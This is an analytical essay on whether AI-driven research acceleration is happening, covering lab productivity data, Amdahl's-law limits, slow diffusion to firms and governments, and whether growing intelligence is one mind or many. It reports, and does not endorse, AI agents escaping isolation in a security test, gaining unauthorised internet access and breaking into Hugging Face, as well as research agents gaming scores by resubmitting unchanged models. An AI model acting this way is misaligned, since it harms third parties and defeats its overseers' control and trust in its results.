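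This power has limits that would matter more with a superintelligence. A government can restrict its own companies but not those of a rival state, and Stratfor warned that the restrictions could give Chinese developers an advantage. An order that blocks customers' access to a model also might not stop the company from using it for research, where a software explosion would take place. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally first, and that existing reporting rules don't adequately cover this internal use. Officials might therefore learn of an explosion only when the company announced its results.

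Officials who did know in time could still cut off the electricity. Large data centres are easy to find and can't move, so a state has real power over any system that depends on data centres in its territory. The government could also take over the project, which would make the leading AI project part of a state that already has an army and a tax base.

Control over territory works less well if the AI can leave. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated during a security test, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running on computers outside their operators' control. A software explosion would make this easier. A system that became a thousand times as efficient could do its original work on a thousandth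 of the chips, so a government would have many more places to search.

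## Is AI research speeding itself up inside AI companies?

AI is speeding up AI research inside the companies that build it, but the speedup is much smaller than the growth in their code. By late 2026, AI agents wrote most of the code at leading companies and ran many of the experiments. People still chose the main questions and decided which results to trust, and this work increasingly limited the pace of research.

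### What the executives said

In 2026 several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had begun, or nearly had. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Elon Musk had been saying the same since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", which is the most cautious of these because an exponential curve has no special starting date.

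Altman had been more careful in writing. In a June 2025 essay quoted in Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without people. Hassabis called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal. When *Forbes* asked the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell whether the singularity had arrived, he replied "No, and nor does Altman", according to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026). Russell meant that Altman's own forecasts put the necessary abilities years away. OpenAI's published aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 supports him.

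Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which a traveller can cross without noticing. He told Business Insider that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* If the comparison is right, even an honest insider's impression is weak evidence, and company executives also have products to sell. Measurements of the research itself are a better guide, although most come from the same companies.

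### Who does which part of the work

AI companies improve their models in a cycle. Researchers choose a question, write code to test an idea, run the experiment and judge the result. They then use the ideas that worked to train the next model, which helps with the next round of research.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers now mostly describe what they want and review what Claude writes. Claude also reviews code, and Anthropic found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

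AI also runs many of the experiments once somebody has defined them. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting program had a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speed-ups in real training.

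In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though researchers also had many more chips. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

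People have kept most of the work at the start and end of the research cycle. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning still made up very little of it. Its staff set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic likewise reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals are worth pursuing.

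AI companies now use their existing models to help train new ones. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves algorithms, including some used to train the models it runs on. Zeeb (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, reports that earlier OpenAI models supervised the training run for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first OpenAI release to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the announcement quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the stage before this as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", and Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes him as adding that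 this was not yet self-improving AI. A year later his description still fits, though AI now improves more and larger parts of the next model.

### Longer tasks

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely used measure of progress that doesn't depend on the companies' own records. It times human experts on a set of tasks, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. This task length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which Anthropic cites to show that progress is accelerating.

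Its own examples are less clear. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours. Task length doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. Both rates are faster than one doubling every seven months, but the second is slower than the first. Three models from one company are too few to show whether the doubling is speeding up or slowing down.

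The measure is also becoming less reliable as the tasks get longer. When METR (2026) revised its test in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. It found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Even if a model can finish a two-day programming task, that doesn't show whether the task was worth doing.

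### From eight times the code to less than twice the research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Code is only part of research, and the other parts may not have sped up.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster but doesn't speed up the rest. The 80 days shrink to 8, so the project takes 28 days. The whole project goes only about 3.6 times faster because the other 20 days of work take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The table shows how many times faster the whole project goes in this and other cases.

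| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does it 10 times faster | AI does it 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80 per cent | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95 per cent | 6.9 | 16.8 |

Making the AI faster soon stops helping much. In the 80 per cent case, even an infinitely fast AI would leave 20 days of work, so the project can go at most 5 times faster. The tasks the AI doesn't speed up used to take a fifth of the project's time and now take 20 of its 28 days. Anthropic already has this problem. Its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck.

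The rule assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work. Researchers can change the mix, for instance by testing ten ideas instead of spending a week choosing one. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that Anthropic's staff must have done this. If coding used to take half their time, and each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, then even instant coding would only double both their research and their code. But they produced eight times as much code. Either they have found uses for code that is now easy to produce, or much of the new code isn't useful.

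Kwa used a standard economic formula that lets code partly replace other work, Y = C⁰·⁵N⁰·⁵, where Y is a researcher's output, C is code and N is everything else. Eight times the code with no change in N gives 8⁰·⁵, or about 2.8 times the output. (By the same kind of formula, the project with 80 per cent of its work sped up tenfold would go 6.3 times faster instead of 3.6.) Other reasonable assumptions about how well code can replace other work hardly change the result. It matters more whether AI writes longer code to do the same job. If the code is 1.8 times as long, a rough estimate from an earlier METR trial, the gain would be about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, but other people at METR disagree with the modelling.

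A researcher who gets 2.8 times as much done still has to wait for chips. Kwa uses an estimate from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that labour accounts for 55 per cent of research progress and computing power for 45 per cent. With the same chips, the overall speed-up is then 2.8⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.8 times. So an eightfold increase in code may have given Anthropic less than twice as much research. This agrees with the company's statement in April that the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling in its overall pace of progress.

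Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. That result is out of date for today's tools. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer ones, but so many programmers refused to work without AI that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit.

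METR has since tried cheaper methods. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that their work in March 2026 was worth twice what it would have been without AI, up from 1.3 times in March 2025. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and performance, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) analyzed 5,305 records of seven colleagues' work with Claude and found that they finished the assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. Its author thinks the true gain is substantially lower, because people give AI the tasks it does best and some they would never have done without it.

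All these figures describe a speed-up, but Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that it was not yet a self-sustaining explosion. Anthropic's code figures are hard to read as a trend. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, more than doubled to 5.8 times in the next quarter, and then rose by about 40 per cent to 8 times in the quarter after that.

### Finding ideas and judging them

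The people in the cycle will remain a bottleneck unless AI learns to choose and judge research. Two studies from August 2026 point to different answers on whether it can.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents find their own ways to reduce ten common faults of AI models, such as deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to disguised harmful requests. A computer could score the results. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed training methods. Each method was used to retrain a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents saw its scores on three to five tests, read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified, and a further test, which the agents never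 saw, was used to check that the improvement was real.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The fault with the smallest improvement was telling users what they want to hear, and the one with the largest was exploiting loopholes in a task. All ten methods did better than the untrained model on the hidden test. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, that comes to roughly $130 before the cost of the chips, while a researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200.

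Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the model without harming its general abilities, and some of those researchers would surely have done better with a second try. In a fairer test of the agents' judgement, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so human guidance added nothing measurable on this sort of problem.

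The other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), used a task without a score. It asked models which of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research was better. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the ratings differed by at least two points, so people should find it fairly easy to agree on them. They estimated that another researcher would pick the higher-rated proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 per cent of the time.

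Random guessing would score 50 per cent on average, and on 92 pairs it would match Fable 5's 60 per cent about one time in 25. Baig and colleagues tested a number of models, and almost all were statistically hard to distinguish from chance, so Fable 5's score may be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

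A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that the researchers seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model did very little thinking and couldn't search the web. Both criticisms are fair. The labels also record which proposals researchers liked, and nobody carried the proposals out to see which would have worked. A model could disagree with the researchers and be right, but finding out would require running the experiments, which is slow and expensive for the questions where judgement matters most.

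The studies suggest that agents do research well when they can find out within an hour whether an idea has worked. Much of AI research is like this. Anthropic argues that big new ideas come years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up the field a great deal even without good research taste. People still have to choose the tests and watch for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

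Anthropic has some evidence that its models' research judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, rated the model's suggestion above the human's in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. This sample favours the models because it includes only moments when the human had gone wrong. On 127 others, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

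### Is the model improving itself, or the company?

In Good's account, a machine designs a better machine. Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment of that kind. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and asked it to correct all ten faults at once. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the version Anthropic released after full training had closed 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and people had supplied the early version, the tests and the chips.

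Most of what passes from one generation of models to the next also passes through the company. A model doesn't go on learning from its work after training. Bostrom compares using one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. The company keeps the knowledge of which experiments failed, owns the code and the chips, and pays for the next training run. Over several years, the company gets better at making AI, and each model is a tool it makes and then uses. This resembles Hanson's imaginary firm UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, more than it resembles a computer that rewrites itself.

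This loop depends on money as much as on cleverness. Kwa notes that the computing power available for AI is tripling every year. If computing power accounts for 45 per cent of progress, its growth alone multiplies the input to research by about 1.6 each year, nearly as much as the whole speed-up Kwa attributes to AI coding at Anthropic so far. The chips come from other companies, and the money for them comes from customers and investors, who pay more when the models improve.

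The companies also still compete for people. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues left to found Discovery Loop, which plans to build a system that automates AI research and use it first on its own designs. But AI is already a substitute for junior researchers. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

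OpenAI's troubles in the summer showed that the unit of AI progress was the company rather than the single model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, managers halted part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In August they restricted the model Astra to more secure computers, and the chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent in the following week. But researchers used the freed chips for other work, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. The company could decide to stop one model's progress while most of its research on other models continued.

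But AI agents are taking on a larger share of the work inside the company. OpenAI's research organisation has 3.1 agent-days for each human day, so agents already account for about three-quarters of its working time, although an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. Whenever a company finishes training a model, it can upgrade most of that workforce at once, which Engelbart could never do.

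Here the gradual process could turn into a single event. The right-hand column of the table gives the speed-up when AI works a hundred times faster than people. A company that automates half of its research goes twice as fast. At 80 per cent it goes 4.8 times as fast, and at 95 per cent, 16.8 times. Automating the last 5 per cent would make it a hundred times as fast, if it had enough chips. A firm could therefore automate tasks at a steady rate for years, with modest results, and get most of the acceleration from the last few. According to OpenAI, those would be deciding what to work on and which results to believe.

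## How fast do gains in AI make other firms and governments more capable?

Firms that adopt AI seriously can get much more work done within about a year, but the number of products they release and discoveries they confirm grows far more slowly. Governments are probably slower still, though the evidence about them is thin. An acceleration inside an AI company could therefore seem abrupt to its staff but gradual almost everywhere else.

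### Capability, use and effect

A new AI ability has at least three dates: when a laboratory first has it, when organisations use it in their ordinary work, and when it changes their output or power. Suppose AI learns overnight to do some job. Organisations adopt it at an even rate over the next ten years, and each needs two years to reorganise before its output rises by half. Total output then stays flat for two years and grows by 3 to 5 per cent a year for the following ten. Nobody could tell from the output figures alone when AI gained the ability.

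These dates are already far apart in science. OpenAI released its October batch of mathematical results in a single day. Isomorphic Labs, a Google DeepMind spin-out that uses AI to design drugs, is still developing its 17 candidate molecules, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. Drugs take longer because they must go through years of trials, while a proof only has to be checked.

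Use also spreads unevenly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of software developers said in 2026 that they used AI daily. A global survey of all kinds of workers, cited in Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, found that 14 per cent used generative AI daily and 6 per cent used agents. Official policy is a poor guide to when people start using AI. Buntz (2026), in *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools*, reports that about two-thirds of the 20 largest drug companies had banned ChatGPT in early 2024. Two years later, 45 per cent of 150 scientists surveyed in drug research and related fields were using public AI tools through personal accounts.

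### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into ten years or less, unless people agree to slow it down. They measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to match it, and estimate that this number is growing at least 25-fold a year. Each year, chips run a model of a given ability about ten times as efficiently, and the stock of chips available for running models grows 2.5-fold, which together give a 25-fold increase. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400 per cent, which is about 600 times as fast.

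This difference matters little while AI contributes only a small part of the total. Once AI's contribution is substantial, the total grows at roughly the same rate as AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI starting at the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers. If that number grew 25-fold a year, it would exceed the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months.

They calculate that making a century's progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work. A rough check gives a similar figure. Research effort growing at 4 per cent a year grows about 50-fold in a century, and making the same discoveries ten times as fast takes ten times the effort, so effort would have to reach about 500 times today's level. In the paper's conservative scenario,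 training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year after it matches that of humans, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and trials will slow research, so they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold. That is still only a thousandth of the increase in their conservative scenario. They expect AI systems to design much better experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so a few slow fields can't stop it.

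The allowance for experiments is a guess, and more thinking can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. The argument about averages is correct, but it makes the conclusion less impressive. If a quarter of all fields moved 37 times as fast and the rest didn't speed up at all, the average would be ten times as fast. By that measure, a century's progress would take a decade, but a hospital that depended on the other three-quarters would improve no faster than before.

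Unevenness is also MacAskill and Moorhouse's main worry. If technology speeds up tenfold and people don't, it is as though everybody were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Institutions also keep to fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration has to give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory committee meetings, and they suggest that this rule may have delayed the first Covid vaccine.

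### The view that organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But they think the pace of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, will limit how fast society changes. They criticise people, including many heads of AI companies, who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle. They are equally critical of people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

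Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. They agree with sceptics that this bottleneck is a reason to doubt that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. But they think sceptics should also ask whether regulators and companies can make drug testing faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers. On this view, an organisation's speed limits what AI can do for it, but people can change that speed.

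Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They argued that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes endanger people. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they summarize another as arguing that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts".

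Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is consistent with other studies in 2026 that found AI's research judgement to be weak, though the next generation of models may do better.

Both sides expect institutions to lag behind the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that inventions will arrive before institutions can cope with them, while Kapoor and colleagues think many of the effects can't arrive until institutions have changed. Which happens depends on whether a new ability has to go through a slow institution before it can have an effect. A drug can't reach the public until a regulator approves it, but a cyberattack needs nobody's approval. OpenAI's agents didn't need Hugging Face to adopt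 them before they broke into it in July. A sudden gain in AI could therefore shift power between firms or states long before it raised anybody's output. Kapoor and colleagues' answer is to make society more resilient, but they describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

### Ten months to double

The most detailed record of a single firm comes from He and colleagues, who followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

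Developers went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. He and colleagues estimated AI's share of this increase by comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracting the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that AI had increased output per developer by 46 per cent by April. Two stricter methods, which compare developers who had started using AI only with those who had not yet started, give 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero.

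Anthropic released two models during the study, in November 2025 and February 2026, that many programmers regarded as great advances. Neither release was followed by a distinct jump in output at the company studied. The researchers also tested for a jump in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an effect as large as those at the real releases. Developers took up each model over several months while also using AI more each month, so sudden improvements in the models reached the company gradually.

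At this company, AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects that began in 2022 or later but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Either way, organisations that run on decades-old software, as many banks and government departments do, shouldn't expect to match the company's average gain.

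### From code to software that people use

Pull requests are still an early stage of making software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the later stages too, using records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many developers who appeared not to use AI were using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

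| What a developer produces | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180 per cent rise in commits thus led to only 30 per cent more releases. He and colleagues did not measure releases, so the doubling at their company may also have produced much less than twice as much finished software.

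Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to people who have to review, test and release what AI writes. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next is only 0.25, so neither can do much to replace the other. If the two count equally, the formula is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is the output of a stage, A is the work that arrives from the stage before and H is human effort. With A and H both starting at 1, doubling A raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying A by eight raises it by 26 per cent, and an infinite A would do no better. If the result then has to pass through another stage of the same kind, the 26 per cent shrinks to 10. Kwa's much higher figure for Anthropic's engineers assumed an elasticity of 1.

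This weakens the argument about averages in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The stages of making one product can't be averaged the way different fields of research can, because the product has to pass through all of them. Firms can still remove a bottleneck by automating the later stages, but the elasticity estimated from today's working methods would then no longer apply.

Counting releases may understate the gain, because each release can contain more than it used to, but this doesn't easily explain the figures for use. New apps multiplied on three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The study also leaves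 out software that companies write for themselves, which a firm would use to improve its own operations.

### More ideas than experiments

Scientists report a similar pattern. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

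About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. Their backlog of untested ideas had grown in 41 per cent of cases and shrunk in about 25 per cent. Codreanu says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46 per cent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of that time checking AI's output.

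The survey recruited from online panels, which may attract keen users of AI, and most of the researchers who ran it work for Google, which sells AI. Both would tend to make AI look more useful, so the growing backlog is the more believable result. The backlog isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a laboratory with more good ideas can choose better ones to test. But Codreanu says in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the study did not examine the quality of the ideas, and about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them towards safer projects.

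### Governments and national output

Governments can install AI quickly when someone in charge insists. Buntz reports that the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude, in 2025, after its commissioner told every centre in the agency to integrate AI by the end of June. The launch doesn't show how quickly or how well the agency now judges medicines. Elsa can't shorten the legally required 15-day notice period for meetings, but officials could announce meetings earlier or lawmakers could change the rule. Either would be the kind of reform Kapoor and colleagues have in mind.

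A study of AI coding tools in the public sector, cited by He and colleagues, found no significant change in output. This finding is consistent with the weak results for older code, but one study of programmers is little evidence about tax offices or ministries, whose work is mostly not programming.

National productivity is an even less sensitive measure. Suppose that the 14 per cent of workers who use generative AI daily all save seven hours of a forty-hour week, as the scientists do, and spend a quarter of the saving on checking. They would each get about 15 per cent more done, which would raise the whole workforce's output by about 2 per cent. Over three years, that is 0.7 per cent a year, a valuable gain but hard to distinguish from an economy's ordinary fluctuations. It would also happen only once unless use or ability kept growing. The computers that firms bought between the 1970s and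 the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and trained their staff, so a delay of several years would not be unusual.

### Better at improving, or only producing more?

If intelligence is growing through firms and states, as the process view holds, some of their gains must make later gains easier, not just increase output. Economists call a technology with this effect an "invention of a method of invention". The industrial research laboratory was one, and Codreanu and colleagues raise the possibility that AI is another.

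The best evidence of organisational learning is that the developers in He's study gained more the longer they used AI. Their output was about 1.5 times its original level after three months and twice its original level after nine. But between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Each doubling of spending therefore went with only about 13 per cent more pull requests. Other things also changed in those months, so these figures don't measure what the spending achieved, but it doesn't look as if each gain made the next one cheaper.

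The company also changed how it reviews code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so it gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is self-improvement in the modest sense that a firm removed an obstacle to its own work, but nobody has shown that it made the next obstacle easier to remove.

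It may even have made it harder, because staff learn how their own software works partly by reviewing code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations and found less human review where there were more signs of automation. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, but less than 30 per cent of the changes from developers who ran fleets of agents. However, colleagues had reviewed only about half of these developers' changes even before such agents existed. An organisation that no longer understands its own software will depend on AI to identify what to improve.

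Science has a comparable problem. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* that AI increases the impact of individual scientists while science as a whole concentrates on a narrower range of questions. James Evans, who worked on this study, is also one of the three authors who say that the next intelligence explosion has already begun. If scientists each produce more but work on the same questions, the scientific community may not be getting better at solving problems.

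So far, the studies mostly show organisations producing more. Demirer expects larger gains from firms that reorganise, and suggests in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that they make teams smaller and move people to the later stages where work piles up. Firms that did this well might absorb each new model faster than the last, which would be good evidence that they were getting better at improving themselves. Even then, most of them would lack the loop that AI companies have, in which the product helps build its next version. The company in He's study sells customer support software, which doesn't help its engineers write the next version. If those engineers speed up again next year, the main cause will probably be a better model from one of a few AI companies.

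## Would the growing intelligence be one mind or many?

The growing intelligence would almost certainly run as many processes at once, but those processes could all serve one goal and have one owner. When a better model from one AI company speeds up thousands of other firms, many organisations become more capable, yet all of them are using the same system. The answer therefore depends on what one counts, and the debate tends to run together three counts:

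- how many processes are running, each with its own record of what it has seen and done;
- how many goals they serve;
- how many owners can direct them, change them or shut them down.

A million copies of one model working on one project for one company are separate processes with the same goal and the same owner, unlike the few hundred people in a village, who have no owner and nearly as many goals as there are people.

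### The scribe and the grain accounts

Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a single giant mind because, in their view, human intelligence was never individual. Language created what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls a cultural ratchet, in which each generation starts from what earlier ones learned. Language models learn from the written record of that process. On this account, AI continues the series of earlier intelligence explosions because social intelligence, rather than abstract reasoning, has moved into computers.

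They say of their Sumerian scribe that the accounting system "was functionally more intelligent than he was". The example shows that people can take part in a system that achieves more than they understand. It is weaker evidence that the system was intelligent. The accounts could preserve thousands of debts after the scribe died, which no human memory could do, but a person still had to think of any better way of keeping accounts. Somebody higher up may also have understood the economy better than the scribe did, and the system would look less intelligent compared with that person.

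Most surviving Sumerian grain accounts come from temples and palaces. A temple needed many scribes to keep its accounts, but those scribes served the temple. So more than four thousand years ago, an intelligence made up of many processes could have a single owner.

The modern version is the "centaur", a group of people and AI. One person may direct many agents, one AI may serve many people, or the mixture may change several times a day. Evans and colleagues also describe an agent that meets a hard problem, copies itself, gives each copy part of the work and combines the results. The copies can do the same in turn. The number of processes grows very quickly, but there are no new owners, and the only new goals are the parts of the job given to each copy.

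They see an early glimpse of such a society in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The example is shaky because people were behind some of what the agents seemed to do, according to research cited in *Autoreflection*, an essay on such sites. But the same research found tens of thousands of language-model agents really interacting there.

### An argument inside one model

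The main evidence that intelligence is social even inside a machine comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote. The study examined models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics and science to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models from the same families.

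Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted instances of four signs of conversation in the reasoning: a question followed by an answer, a change of viewpoint, a clash of viewpoints and a reconciliation. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained questions followed by answers 35 percentage points more often than its ordinary counterpart's, and changes of viewpoint 21 points more often, after allowing for the length of the reasoning. On one chemistry problem, its reasoning broke off partway through with an objection that the molecule wasn't benzene. The ordinary model's reasoning contained no disagreement and ended with a wrong answer, described as "a reasonable estimate".

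Kim and colleagues checked their judge on 1,196 debates between people, with the speakers' names removed. Its guesses at the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the real number, and in two-person debates it matched 82 per cent of the words to the right speaker. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check can't show how many voices the judge would find in the notes of one person who thinks aloud and keeps changing her mind.

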